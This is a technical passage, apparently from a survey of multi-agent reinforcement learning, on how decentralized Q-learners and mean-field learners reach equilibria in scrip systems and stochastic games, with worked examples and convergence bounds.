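Here J is the number of rounds until an agent that starts with k units and uses threshold k spends its last unit. The formula compares this agent with one that turned down the latest job and so has one unit less from then on. Nothing else differs between them until the poorer one cannot pay for a request that the richer one can. The extra unit is therefore worth one service, received J rounds later.

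Suppose the agent makes a request in a quarter of all rounds and is always served if it has money. If nineteen others are also offering to work, it has a one-in-twenty chance of getting the job when somebody else makes a request, so it earns a unit in 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 of the rounds in which it is willing to work. With γ = 0.9, the average of γ^J is 0.093 for k = 6, 0.062 for k = 7 and 0.042 for k = 8. The cost of working is 0.05 and the benefit of service is 1, so the best threshold is 7, the largest k for which the average exceeds 0.05.

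Rough estimates are enough for this. The threshold would be 7 for any chance of earning between 0.01 and 0.07. Errors in the request probability matter more, since 0.22 gives a threshold of 6 and 0.28 gives 8. But after 400 rounds that estimate is typically off by only about 0.02, so the agent should usually arrive at 7 or a neighbouring threshold. By then, Q-learning would have observed each rare pair about twice.

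The method is much faster because the agent uses what it observes at every level of wealth to estimate the same two numbers. A customer who picks at random is as likely to choose an agent with 1 unit as one with 6. The agent can therefore calculate what would happen at 9 units without ever having held that many. It gets the data it needs from its usual behaviour, as long as it sometimes offers to work.

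### The scrip-system simulations

Kash and colleagues tested the method in a model from an earlier paper, *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2007). In that model, only one agent made a request in each round. All agents had the same preferences and could satisfy any request, and they held an average of one unit of money each. A stage lasted 200 rounds per agent, or 2,000 rounds for ten agents and 20,000 for 100. At the end of each stage, every agent estimated its two probabilities and calculated a new threshold.

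Kash and colleagues measured how far the agents' thresholds were from the equilibrium threshold. They report that the method was "quite effective" with both 10 and 100 agents.

They then replaced a tenth of the agents at the end of each stage with newcomers whose thresholds were random. This had essentially no effect on convergence. A newcomer needs only one stage to estimate its probabilities, and 90 per cent of the population stays in place during that stage.

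In another test, half of the agents used stages of 222 rounds per agent instead of 200. The two groups usually revised their thresholds at different times, so a typical stage included a change in the other group's behaviour. The difference had no significant effect either. Kash and colleagues expect that much larger differences in stage length could lead agents to settle on something other than a Nash equilibrium, as happened in earlier simulations of other games.

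These results come from simulations of one game with one set of preferences, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover them. Kash and colleagues did prove a separate convergence result for scrip systems in which agents calculate exact best replies. If the other agents raise their thresholds, work becomes harder to find, so an agent's own best threshold rises or stays the same. If everyone starts by always offering to work and then repeatedly switches to the best reply, the thresholds fall until they reach an equilibrium. The proof requires a large population of sufficiently patient agents, and it doesn't establish whether ten agents with a discount factor of 0.9 would qualify. It also doesn't allow for errors in the estimated probabilities.

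The equilibrium that learners reach can also depend on where they start. Kash and colleagues describe a hypothetical system with equilibria at thresholds of 0, 5 and 10. Best replies lead to 10 from any common threshold above 5, and to 0, where nobody works, from any common threshold below 5. A few estimation errors could therefore send a population of learners that started at 5 to either extreme.

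The shortcut also depends on how the system chooses among volunteers. Kash and colleagues mention later work by Johnson and others, who found that members can be better off if the system prefers volunteers with little money. An agent's chance of getting a job would then depend on its own wealth, so it would need a separate estimate for each level of wealth. An agent that stops volunteering once it has 7 units could learn its chances at 8 or 9 units only by exploring at those levels.

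## When the other agents' states have a stable distribution, since 2010

Work on large games since 2010 gives a more precise meaning to the "well behaved" distribution of states that Kash and colleagues asked for. When an agent takes action a in its local state s, its payoff also depends on z, the list of the other agents' states and actions in that round. Its expected payoff is therefore an average:

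expected payoff of (s, a) = sum over all z of [probability of z] × r(s, a, z)

The agent's chances of moving to each next state are averages of the same kind. Q-learning can estimate them only if the probabilities of z stay roughly constant while the agent collects its visits.

Even when all policies are fixed, learning from a stable distribution of states requires several conditions. A long-run distribution must exist, which it does not if agents keep growing richer without limit. It must be unique, since otherwise the agent learns only about the one the population is in. The population must reach it quickly compared with the time the agent needs for its visits to states and actions. The distribution should also change little when a few agents change their policies, or other agents' exploration and mistakes will make the estimates useless.

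Finally, the distribution should hardly depend on the agent. If two agents share a fixed supply of money, one agent's holding determines the other's. But among 100 agents with an average of 2 units, the other 99 hold 1.93 units on average when the agent has 9, and 2.02 when it has none.

### A network with two regimes

An agent can visit every state-action pair often and still learn the wrong values. Suppose each of 101 agents is either busy or idle. In each round, an agent is busy with probability 0.9 if most agents were busy in the previous round, and 0.1 otherwise. The agent chooses only whether to advertise, and this choice doesn't affect whether it is busy. Advertising gives a reward of 1 if most agents are busy and −1 if most are idle, and not advertising gives 0.

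If most agents are idle, only about ten are busy in the next round, so the network stays idle. It becomes busy only when at least 51 agents happen to be busy in the same round, which takes about 10²⁴ rounds on average. It then stays busy for just as long on average.

An agent in the idle network normally doesn't advertise and explores with ε = 0.05. Its rarest state-action pair, advertising while busy, occurs in 0.1 × 0.05 of rounds, or once in 200. After 20,000 rounds, it has tried this about 100 times and lost 1 each time. Its table correctly shows that advertising is worth 1 less than not advertising in an idle network. But the same agents with the same policies could equally well be in the busy regime, where advertising is worth 1 more. Over an extremely long run, the network is in each regime half the time, so the average advantage is 0.

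With 11 agents, the network changes regime about once in 3,400 rounds, or about six times in the agent's 20,000 rounds. The agent's estimates therefore mix the two regimes and are right for neither. A public count of busy agents would help, because the agent could then keep separate entries for the two regimes. More exploration would not help in either network.

### Mean-field equilibrium

In a very large population, individual luck averages out, so an agent can treat the distribution of the others' states as constant. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2011), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, studied an equilibrium based on this idea. They call it a stationary equilibrium, and other authors call it a mean-field or oblivious equilibrium.

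One can check whether a distribution f belongs to such an equilibrium by finding a policy that is optimal for an agent facing f, then calculating how an agent that uses this policy divides its time among the states in the long run. If the result is f, the policy and f form a mean-field equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the corresponding training loop as "solve, roll out, repeat". Each pass solves an ordinary single-agent problem, so the agent's table does not grow with the population.

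In a finite population the distribution fluctuates, and an agent might do better by tracking everyone's state. Adlakha and colleagues asked when the gain from tracking disappears as the population grows. As in the large anonymous games described earlier, payoffs must be anonymous and continuous, but here they depend on the share of agents in each state. Random events must also affect agents independently, because a power cut that hit everyone at once would shift the distribution however many agents there were.

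The remaining condition is that very few agents occupy very high states. Otherwise one agent may dominate, and the others can't ignore changes in its state. Adlakha and colleagues link this condition to whether the returns to a higher state are decreasing or increasing. In one of their examples, firms pay to improve their products, and a firm with quality level x earns in proportion to (x + 1)^θ, where θ measures how much customers care about quality. A given investment costs the same at every quality level.

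| Step in quality | Gain with θ = 0.5 | Gain with θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
| From 99 to 100 | 0.05 | 15 |

With θ = 0.5, a leading firm soon finds further investment not worth the cost, its product slips back, and the market stays divided among many firms. Adlakha and colleagues proved that for every θ below 1 a mean-field equilibrium exists and becomes a good approximation as the number of firms grows. With θ = 1.5, each improvement makes the next one more valuable. A few firms may then take most of the market, and the distribution may never settle. (The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so it does not prove that the approximation fails in every such case.)

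In another version, firms can also improve by imitating better ones. Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of losing a level of quality each round. On a scale where an investment of 1 succeeds half of the time, the effect of imitation then has to stay below 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Above that, a firm that invests nothing could keep rising as long as others were ahead of it.

Runaway growth isn't a problem in the scrip system, because an agent stops earning at its threshold. Scrip systems also have strategic complementarities, since higher thresholds among the others never lower an agent's own best threshold. As Kash and colleagues report, Adlakha and Johari showed in 2010 that games with this property have mean-field equilibria and that best-reply dynamics converge to them. Agents can even find an equilibrium by responding to the current totals of the others' states. There can still be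 more than one equilibrium, as in the example with thresholds of 0, 5 and 10.

### How money spreads through a scrip system

For scrip systems with fixed thresholds, Kash and colleagues proved that a long-run distribution exists and calculated it. In the simplest case, the agents are identical and can all do every job. If agent A pays agent B in one round, the reverse payment in the next round is as likely as the first was, because A and B have swapped roles and the same number of volunteers compete for the job. In the long run, every possible arrangement of the money among the agents is therefore equally likely.

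The distribution can then be found by counting arrangements. Two units of money can be held by two different agents out of 100 in 4,950 ways and by a single agent in 100 ways, so different agents hold them 98 per cent of the time. With more agents and more money, nearly all arrangements have almost the same wealth distribution, meaning the share of agents at each level of wealth. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) identifies this as the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how many arrangements produce it.

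If every agent has threshold k, the formula is

share of agents with i units = λ^i / (1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^k)

for i from 0 to k, where λ is the number that gives the right average holding. It also has a practical meaning. For identical agents, λ is a willing agent's chance of earning a unit in a round divided by its chance of making a request.

When agents hold an average of 2 units of money and use a threshold of 5, λ is 0.84. About 25 per cent of agents have no money, and 10 per cent are at the threshold. If all agents raise the threshold to 7, λ falls to 0.73, the share with no money rises to 29 per cent, and the share at the threshold falls to 3 per cent. The distribution therefore changes gradually even when all agents change their policies together.

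While thresholds stay fixed, the number of volunteers in a large system is practically constant. This removes most of the second obstacle, the dependence on other agents' states. The first obstacle remains because an agent still has to explore to learn what happens above its own threshold.

The proof does not show how soon the distribution settles. In a simulation with 5,000 agents, an average of 2 units and a threshold of 5, the system started near the predicted distribution and stayed within 0.001 of it for a million rounds. When everyone started with either 0 or 5 units, the roughly three rounds per agent mentioned earlier were enough for the distribution to settle at other population sizes too. Kash and colleagues suspect that the time per agent never grows with the population, but they have not proved it. If it did grow, agents in larger systems might have to be more patient for a threshold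 policy to be nearly optimal.

### When a scrip system crashes

The distribution changes gradually while thresholds are fixed, but a small change in the money supply can make agents change their thresholds until nobody works. Kash and colleagues proved that every scrip system of this kind has a critical average holding. Adding money helps below that level because fewer agents are unable to pay, but above it there is no equilibrium in threshold policies in which anyone works.

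Their formulas show how this happens. Suppose doing a job lowers the worker's utility by 0.05, receiving a service raises utility by 1, and agents discount by 10 per cent over the average time between their own requests. (The agent in the earlier threshold calculation discounted by more over that time, so it chose lower thresholds.) If a very large population starts with a threshold of 11 and repeatedly makes best replies, its thresholds are as follows.

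| Best replies made | Average of 6 units | Average of 6.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |

With an average of 6 units, the agents settle on a threshold of 10, and only about 5 per cent of requests fail because the customer has no money, compared with half when the average is 1 unit. With an average of 6.5 units, the thresholds keep falling. Lower thresholds leave fewer volunteers, so each volunteer finds work more easily and needs smaller reserves, which lowers the thresholds again. A threshold of 4 is below the average holding, so eventually every agent has at least 4 units and nobody offers to work. The critical average in this example is about 6.3 units.

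The Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington, had both kinds of trouble. When it issued too few coupons, couples saved them and stayed at home. After it issued more, business recovered, but eventually most couples felt rich and nobody wanted to babysit.

Altruists, who work for nothing, have the same effect as extra money. In another example from Kash and colleagues, each altruist can meet 1 per cent of requests, doing a job takes away a tenth of the utility that receiving a service adds, and agents make one request a day and hardly discount the future. About 1,150 altruists are enough to make everyone else stop working, however large the network is. An agent without money would be refused only about once in 100,000 requests, so earning money is not worth the effort. Hoarders have the opposite effect, because they take money out of circulation.

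The crash depends on fixed prices. If prices could move freely, Kash and colleagues expect there would be inflation instead, and perhaps also speculation and booms. They advise designers to keep the money supply somewhat below the critical amount, because a small error in estimating that amount could stop all work.

A crash is hard for learning agents to undo. An agent that explores by offering to work in a crashed system gets the job, loses 0.05 and receives a unit that it can hardly ever spend. Its table therefore correctly gives working a lower value than refusing. Universal refusal to work is also an equilibrium even with an average of 6 units, when everyone could prosper with a threshold of 10.

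### Conditions for learning a mean-field equilibrium

The training loop for a mean-field equilibrium can also fail to settle, or it can settle on different equilibria from different starting points. The simplest safeguard is a contraction. Let F(f) be the distribution that results when agents adopt their best policy against f. F is a contraction if, for some constant c below 1 and any two distributions,

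distance between F(f) and F(f′) ≤ c × distance between f and f′

There is then exactly one equilibrium, and each pass through the loop multiplies the remaining error by at most c. Two distributions are at most a distance of 2 apart, so with c = 0.8, 24 passes reduce the error to less than 0.01. In the scrip example with three equilibria, F can't be a contraction, because it leaves each equilibrium where it is and so doesn't bring any two closer together.

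*Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (2025) explains that continuity is typically enough for an equilibrium to exist, while a contraction argument for uniqueness needs responses that change only slightly with the population. Ordinary best replies often don't meet this requirement, since a tiny change in the estimates can move an agent from always offering to never offering. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) gives agents a bonus for choosing their actions more randomly, so their action probabilities change gradually with the Q-values. Under the paper's assumptions, F is a contraction, so the equilibrium is unique and the loop converges to it at a geometric rate. However, the rewards in this equilibrium include the bonus, so it may differ from any equilibrium of the original game.

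Monotonicity is another route to a unique equilibrium, and it allows agents to affect one another strongly. Mguni, Jennings and Munoz de Cote (2018), in *Decentralised Learning in Systems with Many, Many Strategic Agents*, considered games in which agents prefer less crowded states. If v(s, f) is the reward in state s when the distribution is f, the condition for any two different distributions is

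sum over all s of [v(s, f) − v(s, f′)] × [f(s) − f′(s)] < 0

In other words, rewards tend to fall in the states that gain agents. If the reward is minus the share of agents in the same state, the sum is minus the total of the squared differences, which is always negative. The advertising example does not meet this condition because having more busy agents raises the reward.

Mguni and colleagues proved convergence for agents that see only their own states and rewards and respond to the average of all earlier distributions. In a finite population of N agents, the resulting policies are approximate equilibria with an error proportional to 1/√N.

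Accurate Q-values do not always produce a stable policy. *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria via Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* (2025) approximates an endless game with games of limited length. As these games get longer, the state distributions and Q-values converge, but the policies may not. If two actions are equally good in the limit, tiny differences can make each look better in turn. The policies converge only under a further condition, such as a unique optimal policy.

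### Learning without a population simulator

The loop is easy to run with a simulator that can show how the whole population would respond to a policy, but an agent in a running network doesn't have one. In *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games*, Zhang, Chen and Di (2024) used one agent's observations both to update its Q-values and to estimate the population's distribution from the states it visits. They proved that this approximates the full loop and bounded the number of observations needed. But an agent's history matches the distribution of the other agents only if they are all alike and behave as it does. A newcomer among agents with different policies would estimate the wrong distribution.

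*Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* (2022) compares learning with one agent to learning with many. A single agent needs about 1/ξ⁴ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, to find an equilibrium to within an error of ξ. N agents learning in parallel need only about 1/ξ² rounds, but their result has an additional error of about 1/√N. Reducing that error to ξ takes 1/ξ² agents, so the total number of observations is again 1/ξ⁴. For ξ = 0.1, this means 10,000 rounds for one agent or 100 rounds for each of 100 agents.

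*Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) introduced the many-agent method and gives the first bounds on learning time for independent learners in a mean-field game. The method assumes that the population reaches a stable distribution under every policy the agents might use, which may not be true in congestion games. The single-agent method requires only that some policy leads from any state to any other, because it estimates the transition probabilities and computes the distribution from them.

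Independent learners treat their surroundings as a Markov decision process, which is incorrect in a finite population. *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) explains that they can settle in a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own value estimates. Those estimates may be wrong, so an agent might still gain by changing its policy.

An agent may not need to know the whole distribution. In the scrip system, for example, only the number of volunteers matters. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) covers the case where a few unknown summary numbers describe the population's influence, and an algorithm has to discover them from recorded data. It proves a bound on how much any agent could gain by departing from the learned policy, provided the data cover enough different situations. It leaves open how agents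 should explore if they learn such summaries while playing. They would need to see the population in different conditions, which no agent can bring about alone.

### Games in which states evolve independently

A different line of work does not need a large population. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies games in which each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, while its payoff may depend on everyone's. One example is a group of households with solar panels and batteries, located far enough apart that their weather is independent. The charge in a household's battery depends on its own consumption and sunshine, but the price of electricity depends on total demand. The scrip system does not qualify, because one agent can earn a unit only when another spends it.

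If agents look only at their own states and randomise separately, nothing links one agent's state to another's. In the long run, the probability of a joint state is therefore the product of the separate probabilities. If one battery is full 30 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, both are full 18 per cent of the time. Let ρⱼ be the share of rounds that agent j spends on a given state-action pair of its own. When policies are fixed, agent i's expected payoff for its own pair is

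sum over the other agents' pairs of [product of their shares ρⱼ] × agent i's payoff

This is a single number for each of the agent's own state-action pairs. One agent can have a large influence on another's payoffs but none on the other agents' states, so the population needn't be large. The two regimes of the advertising example can't arise, since they depend on agents' states influencing one another.

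The agent doesn't have to visit every joint state, because it learns how its own state changes and estimates the average payoffs it needs from the ones it receives. For ten agents with ten states each, visiting all the joint states would take at least about ten billion rounds. An agent's local cover time, the time it takes to visit all ten of its own states, averages only about 28 rounds if it is equally likely to be in any of them.

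According to Etesami, the 2024 version of this approach required agents to know how their actions affected their own states. A second 2024 method, by Qin and Etesami, removed that requirement but still kept policies fixed for long episodes and needed a signal for all agents to revise them. The 2026 method needs no common timetable. Each agent updates its policy every round, using only its own state, action and payoff.

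The agent plans what share of its time to spend on each pair. It divides each payoff it receives by the planned share of the current pair. For example, if a pair has a planned share of 0.005 and pays 0.6, the agent records 0.6/0.005 = 120 for that pair and 0 for every other pair. If it visits the pair once in 200 rounds, the pair's average record is the correct 0.6. The agent then shifts its plan slightly towards the pairs with higher records. No planned share may fall below a fixed minimum p, which keeps the agent exploring and prevents the division from producing enormous numbers.

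Since all the agents change their policies slowly, an agent's recent data come from almost the same environment as its current data. Slow change therefore serves the same purpose as a stage, but without a fixed period. The proof also assumes that the effect of every agent's starting state fades quickly under every policy. The difference between any two starting distributions must shrink by at least a fraction κ in each round. If κ = 0.1, less than 1 per cent of the difference remains after 44 rounds.

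### What the regret bound guarantees

An agent's regret is the amount by which its average payoff falls short of what the best fixed policy would have earned against the policies the other agents actually used. Etesami proved that, with high probability, every agent's regret after T rounds is at most about C/√T. C depends on the numbers of local states and actions and on the local cover time, and it is proportional to the number of agents. Doubling the number of agents therefore quadruples the number of rounds needed to reach a given regret bound, whereas it squares the number of joint states.

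The minimum share p has a much larger effect. The main term of C contains 1/p³, so halving p multiplies the time for the same guarantee by up to 64. The theorem also applies only once T is at least

256 × S³ × A × H⁴ / p⁴

where S is the largest number of local states, A the largest number of actions and H the longest local cover time under any fixed policy. With ten states, two actions, p = 0.005 and an optimistic H of 28, this is about 5 × 10²⁰ rounds. It is a condition for the proof, and agents may learn much sooner, but it shows that removing the joint states does not remove the cost of rare exploration. A larger p shortens the wait but makes the agents spend more time on bad actions.

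When every agent has low regret, the record of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a shared signal picks one of the T rounds at random, and all agents use their policies from that round. As in V-learning, the policies in the last round may be far from any equilibrium.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard even when the agents' states are independent and agents know how their states evolve, because these games include ordinary games without states. Etesami therefore adds a condition called variational stability. It requires the game to have an equilibrium such that, from any other combination of policies, the agents' gains from each moving alone towards it add up to more than zero. The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies this condition because defecting always gives a higher reward.

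In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. But whatever the players are doing, their combined gain from moving towards the equilibrium is exactly zero, so nothing draws them to it.

Under variational stability, and with update steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the agents' current policies converge to a single approximate Nash equilibrium, whose error decreases as p does. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Etesami also cites a 2026 result by Jordan and Kamgarpour for potential games, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy. When states are independent, agents in these games can learn an approximate Nash equilibrium without communicating, even if they see only part of their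 own state. The number of observations they need is quasi-polynomial, growing somewhat faster than any polynomial.

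## Q-learners that hold their policies fixed while they learn, since 2015

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015), Arslan and Yüksel proved that Q-learners can reach an equilibrium in a large class of stochastic games if they keep their policies fixed for long stages. Kash and colleagues had outlined this idea without a proof.

The proof requires every agent to observe the joint state. An agent doesn't see the others' actions or rewards and doesn't need to know that other agents exist. Once all policies are fixed, each agent faces a Markov decision process, so the ordinary convergence theory applies within the stage. The proof doesn't cover a scrip agent that sees only its own money, and a Q-table that covered every agent's holdings would be far too large.

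### From one stage to the next

Each agent has a usual policy that prescribes one action in every state. With probability ρ per round, it instead picks at random from all its actions, so with two actions it departs from the usual policy with probability ε = ρ/2. The agent updates its Q-table after every round, with a learning rate that shrinks with the number of visits to the state-action pair during the stage.

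When the stage ends, the agent lists all policies that prescribe, in every state, an action whose table entry is within a small tolerance of the largest for that state. If its usual policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent keeps it with probability λ, called inertia, or switches to a policy chosen at random from the list. The agent then resets its table and begins the next stage.

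Inertia prevents agents from endlessly switching actions at the same time. Suppose two agents want to match, but one is taking the first action and the other the second. If both switch after every stage, they never match. If each instead keeps its action with probability λ = 0.5, there is a 50% chance after each stage that exactly one of them switches, so they match after two stages on average.

### Weakly acyclic games

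The theorem covers weakly acyclic games. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every combination of deterministic policies, the agents can reach an equilibrium by switching one at a time to best replies that improve their own values. Some sequences of best replies may cycle, as long as other best replies lead from the cycle to an equilibrium. Teams, in which all agents receive the same rewards, are weakly acyclic because each switch raises the common value. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic because it has no equilibrium in deterministic policies.

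This condition is weaker than the one for stage learning without state, which required simultaneous best replies to stop changing. Here one suitable path is enough, because inertia gives the agents some chance of following it.

Arslan and Yüksel also assume that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other, and that the tolerance and ρ are positive but small enough for the game. Then, for any probability below 1, some stage length ensures that the agents are eventually at an equilibrium with at least that probability. If the stages keep lengthening fast enough, the policies settle on a single equilibrium with probability 1. With stages of fixed length, an unlucky stage can always mislead an agent into leaving the equilibrium.

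A second version of the algorithm covers more games. The agent compares its usual policy with one other policy picked at random. If the other looks better, the agent switches to it, subject to inertia. It can therefore leave a cycle of best replies by switching to a policy that is better than its current one but not a best reply. But the agent tests only one other policy per stage, and an agent with ten states and two actions has 1,023 of them.

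Arslan and Yüksel tested the main algorithm on a Prisoner's Dilemma with two states. The state indicates, with 70 per cent accuracy, whether both agents cooperated in the previous round. If the agents are patient, the game has two equilibria, one in which both always defect and one in which both cooperate when the state indicates cooperation and defect otherwise. The agents used ρ = 0.1, so ε was 0.05, and each run lasted 1,000 stages.

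| Rounds per stage | Average exploratory moves per stage | Share of stages at an equilibrium | Share of stages with the same policies as exact best repliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 78.4% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 92.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99.4% | 68.8% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 99.8% | 77.3% |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 99.8% | 97.1% |

Five exploratory moves were usually enough to reach and keep an equilibrium in this small game. The learners needed far longer stages to match the exact best repliers, probably because early errors often led them to the other equilibrium.

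### How long a stage has to be

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, calculated a sufficient stage length for this algorithm. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

(1/μ_min) × [1/((1 − γ)⁵ξ²) + mixing time/(1 − γ)]

where μ_min is the smallest visit frequency of any agent's state-action pair. Exploration enters the bound here. If an agent spends half of its time in each of two states and ε is 0.05, each unusual action comes up in 0.025 of all rounds. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, the left-hand term in the brackets is 10 million, and the stage lasts 400 million rounds. Halving ε doubles this. The Prisoner's Dilemma agents managed with 1,000 rounds, so the bound can be very pessimistic, but it covers every game of this kind and not just an easy one.

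The accuracy ξ has to be fine enough to rank the actions correctly. How fine depends on the gap, which is the smallest difference between any two unequal Q-values that an agent can have in the same state, whatever deterministic policies the others use. If two actions are nearly equally good, the agents need long stages to tell them apart.

The number of stages can also be large. Even agents that compute exact best replies may have to wait for a stage in which one agent switches policy and inertia keeps all the others from switching. Gao and colleagues put the chance of the right switch in a given stage at no less than 1 in 16 for two agents with four policies each and λ = 0.5. If an equilibrium is never more than two switches away, about 1,530 stages are enough to reach one with at least 95 per cent probability. With ten agents and the same two switches, the same guarantee requires about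 100 million stages. In Arslan and Yüksel's simulations with long stages, a few stages were typically enough.

### When the others' exploration changes the best reply

The other agents' exploration causes another error, which longer stages can't remove: an agent learns a best reply to their usual policies mixed with random actions. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 1.1 if the other agent takes its usual action and −1 if it doesn't. The risky action is better against the usual policy. But if the other agent departs from that policy in 5 per cent of rounds, the risky action gives 0.95 × 1.1 − 0.05 = 0.995 on average, so the safe one is better.

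Arslan and Yüksel bound the effect. With N agents, the chance that at least one of the others makes a random choice in a given round is 1 − (1 − ρ)^(N−1). If such choices can change the expected result of one update by at most D, they shift the agent's Q-values by at most

[1 − (1 − ρ)^(N−1)] × D/(1 − γ)

Gao and colleagues choose ρ so that this shift and the learning error ξ add up to an eighth of the gap. The table shows what their formulas give for the two-state example when γ = 0.9, D = 1 and that eighth is split equally between the shift and ξ.

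| Agents | Gap | Largest allowed ε | Rounds per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0031 | 16 billion |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00035 | 147 billion |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 131 billion |

Halving the gap makes the stage eight times as long, because the agents need twice the accuracy, which takes four times as many visits, and can explore only half as often. Adding agents also lengthens the stages, because each agent has to explore less to keep the combined disturbance small. These limits are sufficient but not necessary, and the Prisoner's Dilemma agents did well with a much higher ε of 0.05.

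### Agents that expect to keep exploring

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, removed the upper limit on exploration by changing what the agents learn. Each agent looks for the best policy given that it and the other agents will keep exploring. In the risky example, the safe action is then correct.

The update uses Expected SARSA, which averages the next state's entries, weighted by the agent's own action probabilities. In the first worked update for the scrip system, Expected SARSA with ε = 0.05 would use 0.05 × 2.30 + 0.95 × 2.40 = 2.395 instead of the 2.40 that Q-learning used.

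For any fixed ρ between 0 and 1, the agents reach an equilibrium among exploring policies with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that the stages are long enough and the game is weakly acyclic when all agents explore in this way. A larger ρ gives the agents more trials of their unusual actions, but they also act at random more often, and the equilibrium may differ from that of agents who don't explore. The theorem does not give the required stage length. The algorithm as written uses a learning rate of 1/(n + 1) at the n-th visit. This type of schedule can be extremely slow for patient agents, but the proof also allows faster ones.

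Martucci and colleagues also make policy changes gradual. Each agent keeps one table for acting and another for learning. After each stage, unless inertia leaves the acting table unchanged, the agent moves every acting entry a fraction α of the way towards the corresponding learning entry. Suppose the old action's value is 1 higher than a new action's in the acting table, but 0.5 lower in the learning table. With α = 0.1, the agent switches to the new action after 11 updates. If the old action's value is instead 2 lower in the learning table, the agent switches after 4.

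Large differences in value therefore take effect sooner, and this can determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperative and defecting equilibria can coexist, a smaller α made cooperation more likely under some payoffs and less likely under others.

### Equilibria that are bad for everyone

Agents that reach an equilibrium may still do badly. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gives an example in which two agents each choose between two actions. For one choice of payoffs, both lose 10 if they both choose the first action, both gain 10 if they both choose the second, and both lose 11 if they differ. Both choosing the first is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this equilibrium is worth 200 less to each agent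 than the one in which both choose the second.

Their remedy has agents try random policies between stages, as well as random actions within them. After each stage, an agent adds up the table entries for its usual policy and compares the total with its best recent total. If it has done about as well, it makes a best reply with inertia and only very rarely tries a random policy. If it has done worse, it tries random policies much more often. The agents therefore stay at good equilibria much longer than at poor ones.

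In an idealised version, the agents know whether their joint policy is the best for the team. Let g be the chance that an agent tries a random policy when it is, κ the chance when it is not, and M the number of policies each agent has. In the long run, the agents then spend at least this share of stages at a team optimum:

1 − Ng/(Ng + (κ/M)^N)

For two agents with M = 4, κ = 0.5 and g = 0.0001, the share is at least 98.7 per cent. With ten agents, g would have to be about one in a trillion to give the same guarantee, because all ten may have to pick the right policies at the same moment. Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that agents who must estimate everything from their own rewards also come to use a team optimum with high probability, given suitable settings. But the required coordination can be as rare as joint exploration, whose rarity slows joint-action learners.

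### Stages that end at different times

The methods so far assume all agents revise their policies at the same times. Without a common timetable, another agent may change its policy during a stage, and the data from before the change are then out of date.

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, showed that a constant learning rate helps an agent recover after another agent changes its policy. Suppose an agent visits a state-action pair 900 times before the change and 100 times after it. The old visits still have 90 per cent of the weight in a plain average, but about 0.02 per cent with a constant learning rate of 0.08.

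The agents also need periods in which nobody changes policy, which inertia makes possible. In the theorem, every stage lasts between T and RT rounds, where R is a fixed ratio, which limits how often one agent can revise its policy during another's stage. If the learning rates are small enough and T is large enough, the agents in a weakly acyclic game are eventually at an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof relies on intervals of T/N rounds in which no stage ends, where N is the number of agents, so ten agents may need stages ten times as long as it takes to learn an accurate Q-table.

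Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated two agents with two actions each and γ = 0.8. In a low-cost state, the agents did best to match each other's actions. In a high-cost state, they did best to choose different actions, which usually took them back to the low-cost state. Each stage lasted a random number of rounds between 5,000 and 15,000, and ε was 0.025. At equilibrium, an agent tries the action it usually avoids in the high-cost state about once in 110 rounds, or about 45 times in the shortest stage. With a learning rate of 0.08, 45 updates leave about 2 per cent of the weight on information from before the stage.

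| Rounds played | Share of 500 runs at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

Outside weakly acyclic games, agents that make best replies may keep cycling among several policies. Yongacoglu and colleagues point to a related method for symmetric games. Under this method, an agent that isn't close to a best reply searches its policies at random. When the stages are synchronised, the method leads to an approximate equilibrium.

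Etesami showed that agents whose local states evolve independently can learn without stages, but they still hold part of their calculation fixed. Each agent revises the limits on its planned shares of time only when its count of visits to a state-action pair reaches the next power of two. A million visits therefore cause only about 20 revisions.

### Independent learning in zero-sum games

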